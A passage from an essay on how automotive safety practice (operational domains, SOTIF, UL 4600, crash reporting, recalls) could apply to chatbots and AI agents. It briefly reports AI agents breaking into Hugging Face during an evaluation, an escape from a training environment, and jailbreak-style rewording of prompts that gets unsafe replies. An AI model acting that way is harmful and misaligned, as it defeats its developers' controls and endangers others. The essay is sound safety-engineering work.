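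Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This suits companies that build products on a general model, since the clinic can assess its chatbot and a bank can assess its own. It is less helpful to a developer whose customers choose how to use the model. That developer could use its logs to find and assess the most common and most dangerous uses, but rare uses would remain unassessed.

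With micro-ODDs, an assistant could instead follow stricter rules whenever it detects a medical question, and different ones when it starts to write code. The developer would test each function within its own small domain and wouldn't have to forbid any of them. The weak point is again the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby note that systems built on language models have no way to perceive the context without AI, so the program that decides whether a question is medical may fail on the same disguised requests as the assistant.

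Developers can also limit who uses a system. An age limit lets them leave children out of the domain if they can find out a user's age. A user can enter a false date of birth, and software that guesses age from conversations will wrongly turn away some adults and admit some children. A child who gets past the check uses a product that nobody tested for children.

Restricted access applies the same idea to dangerous capabilities. A developer might give a model that helps with hacking only to security firms whose identity it has checked, and give everyone else a version that refuses. The developer then doesn't have to judge whether someone is honest from the wording of a message. This works best for abilities that few people need for legitimate work. However, it only restricts who can use the model, and an agent can still cause harm by itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face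 were running in an internal evaluation, so restrictions on customers could not have stopped them.

Restricting what a model can access is the closest equivalent to restricting a self-driving car to a mapped area. If the clinic's chatbot has no connection to the prescription system, no prompt can make it issue a prescription. Engineers can build such limits with ordinary software, which they know how to inspect, but they can still make mistakes, as the escape from OpenAI's training environment in September 2026 showed.

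### When the model's domain is a different one

People describe an ODD in terms that make sense to them, such as fog, motorways or medical questions. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, warn that a learned system may respond to other features of its input, because it works on arrays of numbers and does not share our understanding of a scene. In one example, image-recognition software labels street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Any person could have seen that she was pushing a bicycle, but the system kept changing its classification of her and losing track of her path.

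If Ryan and McDermid are right, a more detailed ODD may make matters worse, because engineers become more confident without learning where the system fails. They would rather test the trained system to find the domain in which it actually works, then add monitors and safeguards for the gaps. They would retrain it only for serious gaps that nothing else can fix, partly because retraining can change where the system works. Their position paper reports no experiments, and they say they are unsure how feasible the idea is.

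Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go some way towards it by deriving an ODD from recorded conditions. Each recorded point, such as a particular altitude and speed, gets a bell-shaped score that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. If α_i is the score that a new condition x gets from point i, its total score is

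α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α_i(x)).

Suppose two points give a new condition scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and all others are too far away to matter. The total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so the condition is inside the ODD if the threshold is 0.6. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the software narrows the bells that contribute most until the score is low enough. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a case from aviation.

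The method can find limits that depend on several quantities at once, which experts often can't specify in advance. But people still choose which quantities to record, so if nobody records whether there is street art on the walls, the ODD will have no limit for it. The method also needs numerical conditions, such as altitude and speed, and a conversation has no ready-made equivalents.

Ryan and McDermid write about driving, but some of the best evidence for their warning comes from chatbots. Galisai and colleagues got many more unsafe replies by rewriting harmful prompts in unfamiliar styles, and OpenAI found that its safeguards on self-harm could weaken in long conversations. In both cases, a person would say the topic had stayed the same. Neither study tested a product restricted to one subject, and there is little public evidence on how well such restrictions hold in use, but the results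 suggest that a limit defined only by topic will be unreliable.

The clinic could apply Ryan and McDermid's advice on a small scale. It could ask its chatbot the same question about ibuprofen in different styles and languages, and at different points in a conversation, and look for the conditions in which the replies get worse. If they got worse after 30 messages, the clinic could end every conversation at 20, a limit that software can enforce by counting messages. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the underlying model, because the new version might fail under different conditions.

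## Incident reporting, safety indicators and the upkeep of lists

A car that stays inside its operational design domain (ODD) will still meet situations that nobody listed, and so will a chatbot that answers only questions about medicines. Safety engineers expect this, so they ask how much risk the unlisted situations may leave and how a company would notice that it had misjudged that risk. To notice, the company needs in-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting safety-relevant events while a system is in use.

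### How SOTIF accepts an incomplete list

Under SOTIF, the standard for hazards that arise without a breakdown, engineers must decide how much risk is acceptable, for example no more than comparable human driving causes, and then give evidence that the remaining risk is lower. They do not have to find every unknown hazardous scenario. Counting injuries would take far too long, so an annex to the standard works backwards from injuries to the behaviour that causes them.

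Suppose a car might brake hard on a motorway for no reason. Let A be the highest acceptable rate of serious injuries from this fault. Most false braking hurts nobody. For an injury to occur, another car has to be close behind (probability P_E), its driver has to fail to avoid a collision (P_C), and the collision has to injure someone seriously (P_S). The highest acceptable rate of false braking is therefore

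R = A / (P_E × P_C × P_S).

As an invented example, if A is one serious injury per 100 million kilometres and each probability is one in ten, R is one false braking per 100,000 kilometres. By the rule of three, driving 300,000 kilometres without a false braking would support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the rate is no higher than R. Testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million kilometres without a serious injury.

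The engineers don't need a list of causes for this test. A shadow under a bridge, a steel plate in the road and something nobody has thought of all count the same if they make the car brake. A heavy tail of rare causes makes it hard to fix failures one by one, but it doesn't spoil the measurement, because the engineers count the total. But the test drives have to resemble real use, and the three probabilities have to be roughly right. The standard also requires the manufacturer to keep watching after launch for risks that it missed or that have changed.

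The method does need a list of dangerous behaviours. For a car, this list seems short, because cars do most of their harm by steering, accelerating or braking at the wrong time. But whether the timing is wrong depends on the situation, and engineers can misjudge that too.

### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products. It dates from 2020 and originated with Philip Koopman, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). A company following the standard writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its product is safe enough for a stated use. The standard contains long lists of things the company has to consider in that argument, but it sets no pass mark for driving. Some entries are compulsory, and the company may leave out others if it explains why they do not apply. An independent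 assessor then checks the work.

The lists in *Event Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) include funeral processions, low-flying aircraft, washed-out bridges and civilians directing traffic. Koopman and Fratrik end by asking readers whether they missed anything. They hoped the lists would grow into a public master list, so that no company would overlook a problem that others already knew about. Such a list can remedy untested categories, but it can't supply an entry that nobody has thought of.

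A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least in serious doubt, and the company has to find out which assumption was wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

A company might claim that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus at most once per 10,000 encounters. If its fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a week, it should expect at most one illegal pass every two weeks on average. At that rate, three or more in a single week would happen by chance about once in 70 weeks, so three would be a sensible threshold. The company can set this threshold without knowing why a car might pass a bus.

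### Where crash reports go

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports from companies that make or operate automated vehicles. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A company must report a crash within five days if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist being hit, or set off an airbag. For the more automated systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle needs towing, and many less serious crashes go into monthly reports.

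An allegation in a lawsuit or a news story is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. But the order covers only crashes, so the company doesn't have to report a car that passes a school bus while children are boarding and hits nobody, although NHTSA can still investigate.

When NHTSA asked to extend the programme in 2026, it explained in *Supporting Statements Part A* (NHTSA, 2026) that the reports help it find possible defects and choose crashes for follow-up. The order does not require anyone to turn a report into a test scenario. An outside engineer who wanted to do so might lack two of the most useful parts, the written account of what happened and whether the car was inside its ODD, because a company can ask NHTSA to keep them confidential. Consumer Reports objects in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*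 that the new version drops some reports and does little about companies that report too few crashes.

Under the United Nations vehicle forum's guidelines for validating automated driving, in-service reporting is meant to confirm the safety assessment made before launch, add important new scenarios to a common database, and share lessons with the whole industry. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles already requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant events to the authorities, including some that are not crashes, such as driving outside the ODD. The UN's 2026 framework also provides for in-service monitoring, though its draft regulation is not yet in force. Such rules make it possible to turn reports into shared scenarios, but somebody still has to write the scenarios, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to withhold the details.

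### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped for a fraction of a second, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

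The car was designed to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the software mistook the impact for a side impact, after which pulling over would have been the normal response. Listing this response as a dangerous behaviour would have been odd, because it was supposed to make people safer.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) identifies several earlier chances to avoid the injury. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the car had predicted paths for the woman and the other vehicle consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. It could have avoided her entirely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Its side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already moving again.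 An outside investigation found no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of hazard SOTIF is meant to address.

The accident involved familiar elements (a pedestrian, a crosswalk, a second vehicle and a collision) in an unfamiliar sequence. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether a car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact, which suggests that nobody had tested it. The missing scenario was therefore a combination of elements that depended on the order of events.

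This type of collision was also rare. Cruise later estimated that one with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering one. Cruise made the estimate in about three weeks from old driving data and simulations, so it could have done so before the accident if someone had thought to ask.

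When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, it counted 1,113 Cruise reports that involved a conflict with a pedestrian but only five collisions (*PE23018 Close Resume*, NHTSA, 2025). An indicator based on these near misses would have had more than 200 times as much data as one based on collisions. It might well have shown that the cars were poor at anticipating pedestrians, but probably not that they would keep driving with a person underneath.

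The written record was also incomplete. Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the whole event on 3 October, but NHTSA found that the report Cruise filed later that day did not mention the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Anyone who had built a scenario from that first report would have added an ordinary pedestrian collision to the catalogue and left out the dragging, which was the new part.

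Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary after the collision on 2 October. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and planned to add it to the driverless ones before they returned to the road, but the company later closed. The update addressed the pull-over but not the car's failure to foresee the first collision. A scenario catalogue should describe the hazard more broadly than the recall did. An entry such as "a tracked person disappears close to the car" would give engineers many tests, including some that don't begin with a crash, whereas "pedestrian under the car after a side collision" would give them only one.

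### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's software already had rules for school buses, so the hazard was listed, but the cars still handled it incorrectly.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo traces the fault to an August 2025 software release. Its cars were already designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, and this feature had not caused the fault before. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The release affected 3,067 vehicles, and no collisions resulted.

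Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, three days before the first of 12 traffic citations. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the cause, and by 17 November every car had new software. Monitoring in service therefore found a fault that the company's tests had missed, but the fix took eight weeks to reach every car, and the cars kept driving near schools in the meantime. A threshold agreed in advance, beyond which the cars would temporarily stop driving during school hours, would have protected children sooner.

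The federal crash order played no part, because there was no crash. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) records that NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 after media reports. Much of the later evidence came from cameras on the buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin had counted 23 illegal passes by late January 2026, some after the recall.

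One of these later cases had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether a school bus with active signals was present. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A test of the car's software alone would not have revealed this failure, because the software worked as intended. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency that investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, also mentions five other vehicles that passed the same bus.

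Waymo met the school district to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns (Lung and Carlson (2026), *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*), but that was apparently not enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal (2026), *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*) to examine whether the recall had worked (Chen (2026), *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). A list with one row for "stopped school bus" would have looked complete throughout, but Waymo needed to test variations of that scenario and repeat the tests for every release.

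### The recalls of 2026

In 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, for the flooded roads and freeway construction zones that had already led to limits on where its cars could drive. Koopman and Fratrik had named floods, construction crews and temporary keep-out zones in 2019. In the flood case the car detected the water, but on faster roads a car might slow down for deep water without stopping (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, NHTSA, 2026).

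The construction case shows how a narrow fix can fail. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved how the cars handled closures, and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

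| Case | Was the danger on a list? | What went wrong | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | The elements were, but probably not the sequence | The car misread the collision and pulled over | Software update to keep the car still after such a collision |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Yes, in state law | A new release made two existing functions conflict | Software update |
| Waymo, floods, 2026 | Yes, since at least 2019 | The car saw the water but did not stop | Tighter limits on weather and location |
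| Waymo, freeway construction, 2026 | Yes, since at least 2019 | The car missed the closure or gave it too little priority | Temporary limits, then a software update |

Only the Cruise case clearly involved something that a longer or better combined list might have included. In the others, the companies needed to better handle dangers they already knew about. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs, and recalls may over-represent known dangers because regulators already have rules for them.

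A crash can also occur without revealing a gap in any list. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road between vehicles near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that by its own model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026) cites a report under the crash order as the reason for the investigation, so the order worked as intended. A child running out from behind a vehicle is one of the best-known tests in driving, so this case raises the questions of how much risk is acceptable and whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school.

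### Residual risk for agents and chatbots

SOTIF's calculation can work for an AI agent, which acts through a limited set of tools. Suppose a developer accepts one serious loss of data per million tasks. If one unauthorised deletion in ten affects files without a backup, and one in ten of those files is very important, the developer can accept an unauthorised deletion in one task in 10,000. About 30,000 varied tasks without a single such deletion would be evidence that the agent meets this limit. Software can detect every deletion, and the developer doesn't have to list the misunderstandings that might cause one.

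A chatbot has no comparably short list of dangerous behaviours, because the same sentence can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another, and words can hurt people in many more ways than driving can. A developer can apply the formula only to behaviours it has named, such as recommending a painkiller without asking about pregnancy, so it can't add up the risk of the rest. Hostile users also change the probabilities, because they look for the cases in which a failure does the most damage.

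UL 4600's way of using lists transfers more easily. A developer could go through a long public list, such as the MIT repository of roughly 1,700 entries, and note for each entry which test covers it or why no test is necessary. At ten minutes an entry, this would take one person about seven weeks, or less if duplicates were removed first. An independent assessor could then challenge weak explanations. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why it was not testing for emotional reliance, a hazard its own GPT-4o system card had described.

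### An indicator for missing categories

A developer that relies on a hazard taxonomy implicitly claims that the taxonomy names nearly all the harm its users meet. An SPI can test that claim. Let n be the number of randomly chosen conversations that reviewers read in a month, and U the number in which they confirm a harm that fits no category. The indicator is

u = U/n.

Reviewers should judge harm in the broad sense, because judging it by the taxonomy would hide the harms that the taxonomy does not cover. A case counts as confirmed if two reviewers independently agree that harm occurred or was likely, and that no category covers it.

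The denominator is n, not the number of harmful conversations, because the unlisted share of harmful conversations can fall even when the list has not improved. Studies report this share when they give the percentage that reviewers label "other". If reviewers find 190 listed harms and 10 unlisted ones, the share is 5 per cent. If a new trick then raises the listed harms to 390 and the unlisted harms stay at 10, the share falls to 2.5 per cent, although the list is no better.

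If the developer claims that unlisted harm occurs in at most one conversation in 10,000 and reviews 100,000 a month, it should expect no more than ten cases a month. With an alarm threshold of 16 cases, about 5 per cent of months would produce a false alarm if the true rate were exactly at the limit. If the rate doubled, the count would reach 16 in about 84 per cent of months. At a minute per conversation, reading each one once would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly ten full-time reviewers, plus time for second opinions. A large developer could afford this. A clinic could not, but it could review fewer conversations and accept a weaker test.

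Once the threshold is crossed, the developer should have to revise the list by a fixed date. Reviewers would sort the unlisted cases, add a category or widen an existing one, and have new prompts written before the next model's release. If the developer decides against a change, it should record the reason.

A rate alone would miss some important cases. One death may matter more than 16 minor harms, so a single confirmed death or serious injury outside the list should also trigger a review. A few similar complaints from unrelated users should too, even if they concern something that never appears in a conversation, such as the withdrawal of a companion chatbot.

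The developer could also keep the indicator low by stretching its categories to fit every case. For example, it could file flattery under "specialized advice" whenever the flattered user had asked about money. Outsiders can check for this by relabelling a sample of cases and comparing the prompts in each category with the cases the developer files there. The indicator measures only whether the list is up to date with the failures that occur, so it can be low even when a model is unsafe.

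### What AI laws require companies to report

The EU's AI Act sets one reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and another for providers of the most capable general models. The first does not apply yet. For the second, the EU's Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it. California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest models, and SB 243 covers companion chatbots. New York's RAISE Act also covers the largest models and takes effect in January 2027.

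| Law | What companies report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | Authorities in the country where it happened | Within 15 days at most, sooner for deaths and infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
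| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", including injuries from loss of control or stolen models, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the largest models | State authorities | 72 hours |
| California SB 243 | How often a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services, and the operator's safety procedures | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 |

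Under SB 53, a user's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not be reportable, because the law is about catastrophes, stolen models and models that escape control. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it might be reportable only under the heading for deception. The EU's reporting duties are broader and would cover a death, but a user's gradual withdrawal from friends is unlikely to qualify as serious harm.

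None of these laws requires anyone to turn reports into a shared test list. California will publish anonymous, aggregated summaries each year, which protects companies and users but may leave testers with too little detail to write a test prompt.

With a small change, incident forms could record which of the developer's categories the incident fits, whether any test covered it, and whether the model had passed. Regulators could then distinguish missing categories from untested ones and from failures in cases that the developer had tested. NHTSA's crash form already has a similar field for whether the car was inside its operational design domain. AI regulators should make this information public, or at least share it with the bodies that maintain test lists.

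### Obstacles and replies

Privacy is a stronger objection to incident reporting for chatbots than for cars, because a conversation may contain a diagnosis or a confession, whereas a crash happens on a public road. However, the developer can send the regulator an invented conversation that produces the same failure, rather than the transcript. An independent reviewer should compare the invented conversation with the original, because the Cruise report shows how much a company's own account can leave out.

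Some harm appears months later or outside the conversation, so conversation logs would miss it. Developers can follow volunteers over time and ask about their sleep, friendships and money, and doctors can report suspected cases as they do with side effects of medicines. Both methods are slow, so the list of these harms will probably always be out of date for the current product. People who volunteer may also differ from those most at risk.

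The cause of an incident is often disputed. A person who became psychotic while using a chatbot might have done so anyway. But companies can be required to report incidents without proof of causation. NHTSA's order requires a company to report a crash to which its car allegedly contributed, and the EU's rule for high-risk systems requires a report if the system was reasonably likely to have been involved. Some of these reports will be false, so regulators shouldn't treat their number as a count of injuries. They are still useful for a test list, since a test of how a model responds to delusions is worth having even if the reported case had another cause.

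Frequent updates make old evidence less reliable, and an update can break something that used to work, as Waymo's August release showed. Developers should record the model version with every incident, turn each confirmed incident into a permanent test, and restart their incident counts after a major release. A popular chatbot very quickly produces enough conversations for a new count, so the delay comes from reading them.

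Chatbot incidents can be counted per conversation, message or completed task, much as car incidents are counted per mile. None of these units, including the mile, carries a uniform risk. For incidents involving school buses, the number of stopped buses Waymo's cars met would be a much more useful denominator than their total mileage. A developer can likewise count medical questions, conversations of more than 100 messages, or tasks in which an agent could delete files. Software will misclassify some of them, which adds error to the rate but doesn't make it meaningless.

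Finally, attackers can read a published list, and so can people who train models to pass the tests. This is a reason to keep the test prompts private, but developers can still publish the categories. An attacker learns little from seeing "fraud" on a list, while other developers may learn from a new category that their own testing has a gap. If a new technique is dangerous, developers can share the details privately and publish them once they have a defence, as security researchers often do with software flaws. An outside assessor needs access to the private prompts, because otherwise a company could add a category to its public list and never write a serious test for it.
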